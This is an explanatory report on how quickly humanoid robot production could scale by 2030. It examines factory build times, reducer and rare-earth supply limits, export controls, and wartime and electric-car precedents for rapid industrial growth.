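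Denain and Rivière do not expect the six-month doubling time to last that long. In their scenario, it lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when the world is making humanoids at a rate of roughly 200,000 a year. That is about a fifth of the rate Musk wants Tesla alone to reach by then.

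## How fast could factories and parts suppliers raise robot output?

If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, according to Denain and Rivière. Ten million is about 2% of 450 million, the lowest estimate of how many robots it would take to double world output.

Denain and Rivière assume that manufacturers could sell every robot they made, and that human managers and workers would run the expansion. Output would then depend on how quickly companies could build factories and suppliers could make more parts, especially the gears in robots' joints.

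### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started. Beyond construction, engineers have to install and test precision equipment and train the staff. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more.

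Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Tesla is also converting car lines to make its Optimus humanoid. CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026) reports that Tesla announced the closure of its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont in July.

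To work out how much floor space the industry would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility wants to make 10,000 humanoids a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60% of that:

6,000 humanoids ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

10 million humanoids ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

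That is about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. The calculation assumes that factories make 0.09 robots per square foot each year, which is 12 to 40 times what Agility has achieved at RoboFab, where it currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, which suggests that the assumption is realistic for a mature production line.

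Building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, or 2,000 per plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that another 40,000 to 120,000 people would run them, based on staffing ratios at battery and car factories. That estimate may be far too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, or one for every 12 robots a year at the assumed output. At that ratio, making 10 million humanoids would take more than 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer workers per robot, but output per worker would have to be about seven times RoboFab's to bring the total down to 120,000. China could probably find 800,000 factory workers, so staffing is unlikely to be the main limit in either case.

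Companies can also raise output at existing factories. Figure, an American humanoid maker, says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. That would be 8,760 robots a year if the line never stopped, or about 2,100 if it ran 40 hours a week. Figure had delivered just over 350 of this model when it made the claim, so it had not yet kept up that pace for long.

Making 450 million humanoids in one year would take 5 billion square feet of factory space, or about 900 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world's car industry, which makes about 90 million vehicles a year, would need less than a fifth of that space at the density Denain and Rivière use.

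### Why gears would run out first

A precision reducer is the gear unit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, while a knee or shoulder must turn slowly and with a lot of force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 converts 3,000 turns a minute into 30 and, after friction losses, multiplies the torque by nearly 100. This lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. The gears must also fit together with almost no play, because a tiny error at the hip becomes a much larger one at the foot.

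A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as those in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, use a thin gear that flexes as it turns and are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each part by the number in a typical robot. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and their model humanoid has six:

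3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Suppliers make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots with four each. They also make about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, enough for a million humanoids with 12 each.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
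| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Encoders measure the angle of a joint, and the screws convert a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. Other parts are far more plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

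These ceilings assume that every part made in the world goes to one kind of robot, but other buyers would still need some of those parts. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and a typical arm has about six joints, so those robots alone probably used more than 3 million reducers. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière think their estimates of current output may be too low for parts such as motors and screws, because public data are scarce.

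A Chinese estimate suggests that strain wave reducers could be scarcer than the table implies. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites China Insights Consultancy's estimate that shipments for robots in China reached 1.4 million in 2025. At 12 per humanoid, that would be enough for about 117,000 humanoids, even if industrial robots used none. China installs most of the world's industrial robots and makes nearly all its humanoids, so robots elsewhere are unlikely to account for the remaining 10 million or so of the table's 12 million. Either most strain wave reducers go into other machines, or world output is well below 12 million.

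### How quickly reducer output could grow

Reducers should be much easier to scale up than computer chips. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers have tolerances in micrometres rather than nanometres, and that factories do not need clean rooms to make them. They expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, a 10- to 30-fold increase could support 5 to 15 million a year.

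Quadrupling robot output between 2025 and 2030 would require it to grow 32% a year, while a 10-fold increase would require 58% and a 30-fold increase 97%. China's output of robot reducers was 44.4% higher in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures in Wang (2026), *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发*. At that rate, output would rise about sixfold in five years, enough for roughly 3 million humanoids. China Insights Consultancy forecasts that 20.7 million strain wave reducers for robots will be shipped in China in 2030, enough for 1.7 million humanoids if all of them went into humanoids.

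Robot makers can also respond to a shortage by changing their designs to need fewer of the scarce parts. Many Chinese humanoids have larger motors with very little gearing, which reduces the need for expensive precision reducers, according to Alden's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. Western companies tend to choose smaller motors with high-ratio strain wave gears. Alden argues that precision reducers are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers, but *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the parts that most restrict American production, along with motors, sensors, batteries and computers.

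Some robots may not need such precise gears. Bethel and colleagues note that researchers have never systematically measured how much play in the gears software can compensate for before a robot's work gets worse. If software can make looser gears good enough, many more suppliers could make them.

### Dexterous hands

The model humanoid in these calculations has fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current Tesla Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, per hand, and that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other companies copied that design. If robots needed three times as many reducers of every type, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 170,000.

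The ceiling could fall even further for strain wave reducers. If every actuator in two such hands needed one, each robot would need about 112 instead of 12, and today's world output would supply only 107,000 robots. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those for other joints, so suppliers might need new production lines.

However, some new hands have no finger reducers. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) reports that the Chinese company BrainCo makes one with direct-drive joints, in which the motor turns the finger without gears. High-end hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,490). Denain and Rivière also think that simpler hands can be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, the most likely early markets, because better software can make up for basic grippers. But the estimates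 of how many robots it would take to double output assume that the robots can do every manual job, and robots with simple hands could not.

### What suppliers are planning

Many Chinese suppliers are expanding, and some are automating production. They increasingly sell complete joints that combine a motor, reducer, sensor and controller. *Fully Automated Robot Joint Line Goes Live in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these joints make up nearly half the cost of a humanoid. The Shanghai line, owned by the Chinese company EYOU, can make 100,000 joints a year, with plans for 300,000.

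EYOU sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, its brand director told Global Times. A million joints would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. EYOU's automated line can make far fewer joints than that, even after the planned expansion, so most would have to come from elsewhere.

Automation also improves quality, which matters more when a machine has many identical parts. Gasgoo, a car-industry news site, reports that manual lines can get defects down to about 0.1% of joints, while EYOU is aiming for 0.01%. If each robot has 30 joints, about 3% of robots will have at least one bad joint at the 0.1% rate, compared with about 0.3% at the 0.01% rate.

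Fulin Precision, a Chinese parts maker, plans to build a factory that can make 2 million robot joints a year, Wang reports. The first phase will provide all of that capacity and cost 250 million yuan, or about $37 million. At that price, enough factories to supply joints for 10 million humanoids would cost roughly $4 to 8 billion, while the robots would sell for a total of $300 billion at $30,000 each. Even if Fulin has badly underestimated its costs, a lack of money is unlikely to limit joint production.

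Uncertain orders are a bigger problem. Fulin has so far made its joints only in small batches, and it will decide on its second phase according to demand. An investment manager told Wang that suppliers should not treat sample requests or sales forecasts as firm orders, and should expand in stages. This makes sense for a single company, but if every supplier does it, the industry will have little spare capacity when demand begins to surge.

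Other suppliers have plans on a similar scale. Shuanglin can make 100,000 roller screws a year and wants to reach a million (Kommersant, *Китай запустил первый в мире завод по производству суставов для роботов*, 2026). Leaderdrive, a large Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, plans to sell shares in Hong Kong partly to pay for more capacity (Gasgoo, *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*). In Taiwan, Apex Dynamics expects planetary reducers to drive its growth in the second half of 2026 (Liao, *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*, 2026).

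Tesla wants to make a million humanoids a year, but other robot makers are planning for tens of thousands. Unitree has committed to a capacity of 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds, according to I-Connect007. UBTECH is working with Siemens to reach 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026).

### Rare-earth magnets

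The ceilings in Denain and Rivière's study do not cover magnets, which nearly all robot motors need. The strongest magnets contain the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. Robot motors run hot, so their magnets also need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, heavy rare earths that are much scarcer.

Alden estimates that a humanoid needs 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets, containing about 0.9 kg of light rare earths and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Ten million humanoids a year would use about a tenth of the light rare earths sold worldwide in 2024 and 12% of the heavy ones. That is a lot for a new industry, but electric vehicles already use as much heavy rare earth as 26 million humanoids would. The estimate for heavy rare earths could be wrong by up to half, because robot makers do not disclose how heat-resistant their magnets are.

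Magnets would be a much more serious problem for a robot workforce large enough to double world output. At Alden's average per robot, 450 million humanoids would need almost five years of the world's current supply of light rare earths and more than five years of its supply of heavy ones.

Companies can reduce their use of rare-earth magnets in several ways. Alden thinks ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, could work in most joints, though the motors would be about 30% heavier. Higher gear ratios allow smaller magnets, but they require precision reducers, which may also be scarce. Makers of industrial robots are already using less magnet material per robot. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* forecasts that their magnet use will rise by 9% in 2026 while production rises by 15%, which would mean about 5% less per robot.

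Copper is a much smaller problem. S&P Global estimates that 10 billion humanoids would need 16.5 million tonnes, or 1.65 kg each. At that rate, 10 million humanoids would need 16,500 tonnes.

### Export controls and import bans

China accounts for more than 91% of the world's refined rare earths, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, Musk told investors that the rules had disrupted Optimus production, CursDeGuvernare reports.

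In October 2025, China announced much wider rare earth controls, which would have covered foreign products with even traces of Chinese material (Baskaran, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, 2025). China suspended them the following month as part of a trade deal with the United States. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The licence requirements from April 2025 are still in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

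Tighter controls would probably change where companies build robots more than they would reduce the world total, since almost all humanoids already come from China. Companies elsewhere could get some light rare earths from refiners outside China. Alden calculates that these refiners produce enough for 8.7 million humanoids a year, if no other industry used any. But countries outside China produce almost no heavy rare earths.

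On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds for sale. Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* notes that the government can still approve some case by case. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that the United States was the largest overseas market for Chinese humanoids in 2025. But most of the Chinese industry's robots go to customers in China, and an analyst at Omdia told Liu that he expected the ban to have little effect on the industry's growth.

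The ban matters more for American production. No American supplier winds the motors that move humanoids, according to Bethel and colleagues, and robots assembled in the United States also depend on foreign sensors and wiring. They expect building a domestic supply chain to take about a decade. The United States has been trying to build one for drones since 2020 and has not finished.

Chinese robot makers have most of their suppliers nearby. One company at a Beijing robotics conference told Global Times that it could find about 80% of its core components within 10 km in Shenzhen. When a part fails, the company's engineers can be at the supplier's factory the same day. But a single disruption can stop many suppliers at once if they share one region. Denain and Rivière count the whole world's supply of parts as one pool, so their ceilings would be too high if trade barriers kept parts from the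 factories that needed them.

### Chips and memory

A humanoid also needs a powerful onboard computer if it has to react quickly or work without a reliable network connection. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible limit for drones, but their ceilings do not include these humanoid computers. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for humanoids, has up to 128 gigabytes of memory. At that maximum, ten million would require as much memory as 160 million phones with 8 gigabytes each, which is more than a tenth of the number of phones sold worldwide in a year.

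The chip industry could probably supply that much over several years, but robot makers would have to compete with data centres for memory and processors. New chip plants take years to build, so a chip shortage would last longer than a reducer shortage. Companies could use less memory by running smaller AI models on the robot, or by sending slower planning tasks to a data centre.

### Output by the end of 2030

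Denain and Rivière combine factory construction times and reducer supply in a scenario where humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and buyers want as many as they can get. The world is then making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid production.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
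|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These are annual rates at the end of 2030. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers, and would probably also require simpler hands. Denain and Rivière got a higher range of 10 to 30 million from a comparison with wartime production, but they lowered it because of the limits on factories and parts. Drone production can grow faster because it does not need specialised factories.

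Fewer robots would be at work than these annual rates suggest, because most of the growth comes near the end. If annual output rose at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 humanoids to 10 million, manufacturers would make about 7.5 million in those three years. If it rose to 15 million, they would make about 10 million. The building period in 2028 would make the real totals lower. Even 10 million humanoids would raise world economic output by no more than about 2%.

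Raising output from 200,000 to 10 million in three years means doubling it every 6.4 months. At that pace, starting six months earlier or later would almost double or halve the final rate, so the date of the demand shock matters as much as any shortage of parts.

### What AI and robots could add

Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out two things that could speed up production: robots that help build more robots, and AI systems that manage the expansion. They expect robot labour to matter only after manufacturers have delivered large numbers of capable robots. Robot labour plays a small part today. TechRadar's *They're building each other* describes a 1X video in which the company's Neo humanoids help in the factory, but large numbers of people still assemble the robots.

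Capable humanoids could take over the factory jobs quickly. If making 10 million robots a year took 800,000 people, about 190,000 humanoids working nonstop all year at human speed could replace them. But manufacturers could also hire people, so replacing workers alone would not raise output much. Robots would help more by building factories faster and making the machine tools that suppliers need. If this saved a full year, output could reach 37 million a year by the end of 2030, and the total made since 2027 would be about 28 million. Saving a full year is a generous assumption, since most of the robots that could do this work would not be built until 2029 or 2030.

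AI managers could help sooner because they would not have to wait for robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to raise physical production first by directing human workers, many of whom are much less productive than the best. In China, AI might cut factory construction from the usual 10 to 12 months to the 6 to 9 months of the fastest projects. Saving three or four months would raise output at the end of 2030 from 10 million robots a year to about 14 or 15 million. The gain could be larger in Western countries, where factories take much longer to build.

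If robots saved a year and AI managers saved another four months, the industry would make about 43 million humanoids between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. That is less than a tenth of the 450 million in the lowest estimate, and suppliers would need far more reducers, magnets and chips than Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

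## How fast did earlier industrial build-outs grow?

Output of single products has often more than doubled in a year, even for products as complicated as bombers. Whole economies have grown that fast only in very unusual cases, such as when a small country starts pumping oil. From 1940 to 1943, American factories raised their output of military aircraft 14-fold, while the US economy grew by about 64%.

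### Six wartime cases

Denain and Rivière studied six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. They compared annual output multipliers before and after each shock, where a multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year. Dividing the later multiplier by the earlier one shows how much growth accelerated.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
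|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

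Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks accelerate growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The accelerations for fighters, tanks and shells fall within that range, but those for synthetic rubber and drones do not. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government funding.

The figure of 32% annual growth for drones is hard to interpret, but it probably describes a much broader world total than wartime production alone. Small workshops without traditional factories began making first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, for the war, and output passed 2 million a year. At 32% annual growth, an industry making 100,000 drones a year would need about 11 years to reach that level.

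### From tanks to humanoids

Denain and Rivière apply these cases to their scenario of a demand shock at the end of 2027, with output at 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling every nine months. That doubling time is equivalent to an annual multiplier of 2.52. Accelerating it by 1.4 to 2.2 and continuing for three years gives:

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million humanoids a year

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million humanoids a year

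Denain and Rivière give a rounded range of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The same method gives 15 to 60 million a year for quadrupeds and 150 to 600 million a year for drones and wheeled robots. Quadruped output would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of the more established types every 10 to 16 months.

Under the projection for humanoids, output has to rise 3.7-fold every year to go from 200,000 to 10 million in three years. Only US tank and synthetic rubber output grew that fast. To reach 30 million, humanoid output has to rise 5.3-fold every year, faster than in any of the six cases. The projection is so high because it applies the wartime acceleration to an industry that is already growing very quickly. If humanoid output instead grew at the same rate as US fighter output did after the shock, it would reach 4.4 million a year.

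US tanks are the closest match because they were the only product whose output was already more than doubling each year. Applying their acceleration of 1.7 to humanoids would give about 17 million a year, less than 4% of the 450 million in the lowest estimate of what doubling world output would require.

### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, has annual figures for the whole American aircraft programme.

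| Year | Military aircraft | Growth | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 184% | 24.6 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 219% | 90.5 | 268% |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 146% | 314.8 | 248% |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 80% | 758.8 | 141% |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 12% | 1,101.1 | 45% |

These growth rates come from dividing each year's total by the previous year's, and the chapter's percentages differ slightly for some years. Weight, which includes spare parts, is the better measure because manufacturers moved from light trainers to heavy bombers. It rose 45-fold in four years, doubling about every nine months.

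The starting figure is less certain. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for 1939, which would make the increase in the number of aircraft 105-fold instead of 45-fold. But the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* reports output of 143 military aircraft in January 1939. At that rate, factories would have passed 921 by July, so the lower figure probably leaves out some types of aircraft.

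Percentage growth slowed after 1941, although annual output rose by more planes in 1942 than in 1941, and by more again in 1943. Had it kept growing at 219% a year, the industry would have made about 630,000 planes in 1944. Heavy bomber output followed the same pattern from a much smaller base. It rose more than eightfold in 1942, from 313 to 2,576, then 3.7-fold in 1943 and 1.7-fold in 1944.

Growth slowed in the last year mostly because the armed forces cut their orders after monthly output peaked in March 1944. The country had enough factories to make more munitions than it did that year, so the 12% growth is not evidence of a physical limit.

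Other countries' aircraft industries grew much more slowly during the same war, despite urgent demand and government control. Japan's output rose 6.3-fold between 1939 and 1944, Germany's 4.8-fold and Britain's 3.3-fold. All three started with at least twice as many planes as the United States, and bombing damaged German and Japanese factories.

### Three years to full production

The American aircraft industry began expanding well before the United States entered the war. By June 1940, Britain and France had committed $72 million to enlarging American aircraft plants and speeding up production. This made production peak as much as a year earlier, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", another chapter of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

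In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Manufacturers then spent the summer disputing profit limits and tax rules with the government. In the 100 days to 20 August, the War Department signed contracts for only 343 combat aircraft.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane. Older factories, many with new extensions, supplied most of the aircraft in the first year of the war. A new assembly plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, including 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. Expanding an existing plant took about 21 months.

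If robot factories took 31 months to reach full operation, those started at the end of 2027 would do so in mid-2030. Construction in China is now much faster, but a factory can take much longer to reach full output than to make its first product.

Machinery was a bigger obstacle than buildings. About 61% of the money the Army Air Forces put into expanding factories went to machinery, and 35% went to construction. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were scarce until the end of 1942. One plant in Omaha had only half its tools on the day it was supposed to be fully equipped. As tools became easier to get, manufacturers ran short of aluminium, and later they worried about finding enough workers.

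Car factories helped the war effort, though not quickly. The government stopped production of cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942, and by June the industry was using about 66% of its machine tools for war work. Car companies had claimed they could convert only 10 to 15%. But converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took around 23 months, about as long as building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took that long to make.

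According to the aircraft industry's newsletter Planes, the car industry supplied half the aircraft engines and about 10% of the planes, and took around three years to reach mass production. Aircraft makers had reason to play down the contribution of companies they feared as competitors, but Ford's record supports the three-year figure. Planners chose Ford around the end of 1940 to make bomber parts at a new plant in Willow Run, Michigan. Ford delivered its first complete bombers in September 1942 and reached its peak of 428 a month in August 1944.

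### Workers, productivity and spare parts

Employment in the aircraft industry rose from about 100,000 in January 1940 to 2.1 million in late 1943, according to Levenson's *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), written for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women made up about 5% of workers in airframe plants in January 1942 and 40% by August 1944.

Levenson's monthly figures make it possible to separate the effect of more workers from that of higher productivity. Between January 1941 and May 1944, the weight of aircraft accepted each month rose 30-fold. The number of airframe workers, including subcontractors' staff, rose 6.6-fold, and output per worker rose 4.6-fold:

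6.6 × 4.6 ≈ 30

Some of the gain in productivity came from longer hours in 1941, but most came from workers making more per hour. Manufacturers had previously built planes in small batches, with skilled mechanics adjusting parts by hand. Assembly lines broke the work into simpler tasks that new workers could learn quickly. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed for a B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

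Hiring also lowered output per worker in the short term. The airframe workforce grew from about 594,000 in July 1942 to more than a million in February 1943, while monthly output per worker fell from 46 pounds to 43. Workers left so often in 1942 that manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase employment by 1,000.

The pressure to deliver complete planes led manufacturers to neglect spare parts. In May 1941, a lack of parts kept an average of 30% of one fighter group's planes out of service. By that summer, the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for spares. A robot industry that focused on the number of robots shipped could make the same mistake, especially with joints that wear out quickly.

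Frequent design changes also caused problems, so manufacturers kept making standard models while separate centres modified the finished planes for different theatres of war. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Humanoid robot designs are also changing quickly, and companies that automate production too early may have to replace expensive machinery.

### Electric cars in China

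Electric cars show how quickly output can grow without a war. China's car industry association counted about 75,000 sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2014 and 12.9 million in 2024. On average, sales grew by 67% a year, doubling about every 16 months.

| Period | Annual sales at start and end | Average annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 75,000 to 507,000 | 2.6 |
| 2016–2018 | 507,000 to 1.26 million | 1.6 |
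| 2018–2020 | 1.26 million to 1.37 million | 1.04 |
| 2020–2022 | 1.37 million to 6.9 million | 2.2 |
| 2022–2024 | 6.9 million to 12.9 million | 1.4 |

Growth almost stopped when the government cut subsidies in 2019, then recovered as prices fell and better models appeared. The fivefold increase from 2020 to 2022 is an encouraging precedent for robots because it shows that sales of a large, complicated product can more than double annually even when companies already sell over a million a year.

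However, China's total vehicle sales rose by only about 6% in those two years, from 25.3 million to 26.9 million. Electric cars were mostly replacing petrol cars, so manufacturers had to expand battery production enormously but could get steel, glass, tyres and seats from existing suppliers.

The early years of electric vehicle sales are a less favourable precedent. Sales reached 331,000 in 2015 and rose 3.8-fold over the next three years. The same increase from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 would give about 760,000 a year by the end of 2030, close to IDC's latest forecast for that year. Reaching 10 million a year would require a 50-fold increase. Electric vehicle sales took about nine years to grow 39-fold, reaching 12.9 million in 2024.

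### The fastest-growing economies

The US economy grew 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943 in real terms, according to BEA's historical figures. These are the fastest years in an annual series that starts in 1930, but an economy growing at that pace takes more than four years to double. Output almost doubled between 1939 and 1944.

The whole US economy grew much more slowly than its fastest-growing products because those products made up a small share of output. The value of aircraft production rose 30-fold, from $552 million in 1940 to $16.7 billion in 1944, but even then it was only about 7% of US output. Most of the economy consisted of food, housing, transport and other goods and services that grew slowly or shrank.

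The table compares growth in the wartime United States with other years of unusually fast growth. The figures for other countries come from the World Bank and official statistics, and later revisions have changed some of them considerably.

| Economy and year | Real growth | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942 | 19% | War production and idle labour |
| China, 1970 | 19% | Recovery from the Cultural Revolution |
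| China, 1984 | 15% | Market reforms |
| China, 2007 | 14% | Investment and exports |
| Guyana, 2022 | 63% | New offshore oil |
| Libya, 2012 | over 80% | Recovery from civil war |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1997 | about 150% | New offshore oil |

China's economy would double about every five years if it kept growing as fast as it did in its fastest years since reforms began in 1978. Hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to more productive work, and companies could adopt machinery and methods that richer countries had already developed. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, and its output has not grown by as much as 7% in any year since 1961.

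Equatorial Guinea's economy more than doubled in a year, but the country had only about half a million people. Guyana had about 800,000 when its oil output more than doubled in 2022. The oil was already in the ground, foreign companies brought in a production vessel built in Asia, and Guyana could sell the oil abroad, so the country did not have to double its farms, houses or factories. The rest of Guyana's economy grew by about 12% that year, which is fast but far below the 63% growth of the whole economy.

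The world as a whole cannot import its equipment the way Guyana imported its oil vessel. If one country grew very quickly by buying robots from China, China would first have to increase production.

Recoveries from a collapse are also poor precedents. Libya's output fell by about half in 2011, when war stopped most oil production. It grew by more than 80% the next year because the wells and pipelines were still there, but the economy remained smaller than in 2010.

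### Changes between eras of growth

Annual doubling looks less implausible against a much longer record of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, farming populations about every 900 years, and the industrial world economy about every 15 years, though recent growth has been slower.

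In each new era, the economy grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. Hanson calculates that if another transition followed the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable break from normal growth. He thinks machines that replace human labour could cause such a transition, because workers earn about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

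This pattern is based on only two transitions, and estimates of output thousands of years ago are very uncertain. The transition to industry also took centuries. Hanson's three-year figure depends on the next transition being faster in proportion to the new growth rate, which is the point in dispute. Growth rates have changed dramatically before, but that does not show that factories and power stations can expand fast enough for output to double every year.

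### How far the wartime comparison holds

War production could grow quickly partly because it used resources from the rest of the economy. About 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940, and many women who had not had paid jobs went to work in factories. Car companies stopped making cars and contributed engineers, buildings and machine tools. In January 1942, a War Department official warned that aircraft would need more than 80% of aluminium production. The government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

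Robot makers could do the same while their industry is small. But even if suppliers could deliver the parts, converting every car plant in the world would end the production of new cars and yield only about 80 million humanoids a year, at the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume.

An economy that doubles everything cannot get its resources by shrinking other industries. It needs more steel for cars, buildings and machine tools as well as for robots. Worldwide unemployment is also only about 5%, so proportionally much less labour is idle than in the United States in 1940.

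Denain and Rivière point out that capable robots might create a much larger economic incentive than any of their wartime examples. Private companies would have more money to spend and stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck, but they could not order whole industries to change production as wartime governments did. Demand might also last longer, because employers could keep buying robots as long as the machines earned back their purchase price, whereas aircraft production stopped growing once the armed forces had enough planes.

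No earlier build-out produced machines that could do most of the work of the build-out itself. American aircraft makers had to recruit and train two million people, and many soon left. A new robot could start with everything existing robots had learned by copying their software, which would avoid much of the cost of hiring inexperienced workers.

AI could also relieve the shortage of managers. The five largest airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to expand management was one of the main limits on growth. Even with AI managers, factories would still have to wait for machine tools and materials.

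Even with these advantages, robot production would have to grow far faster than anything in the wartime record. To go from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 450 million three years later, output would have to rise about 13-fold every year. American heavy bomber production came closest to that rate, growing eightfold in 1942, but that required only about 2,300 extra planes.

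## How quickly can robots be put to useful work?

Companies need weeks or months to get a humanoid working at a single task, and most of these robots are slower than the people they are meant to replace. Fewer than one in five of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses, mostly for trials. Better software could speed up deployment considerably, because a company can copy an improvement to every robot it has already sold.

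### What humanoids do now

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. In data collection, people guide robots through a task many times to record training data for AI. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, which together came to about 4,000 robots.

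Most of the growth since then has come from service work. IT之家 reports that AgiBot should have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and that Galbot's robots have moved from a pilot to daily work in pharmacies. Companies are still mostly testing whether humanoids can do the job in factories and warehouses. Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027, among logistics companies, electronics makers and car-industry suppliers.

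A robot that greets visitors adds to GDP if a theme park pays for it, but theme parks and reception desks could use only a tiny fraction of the robots needed to double world output.

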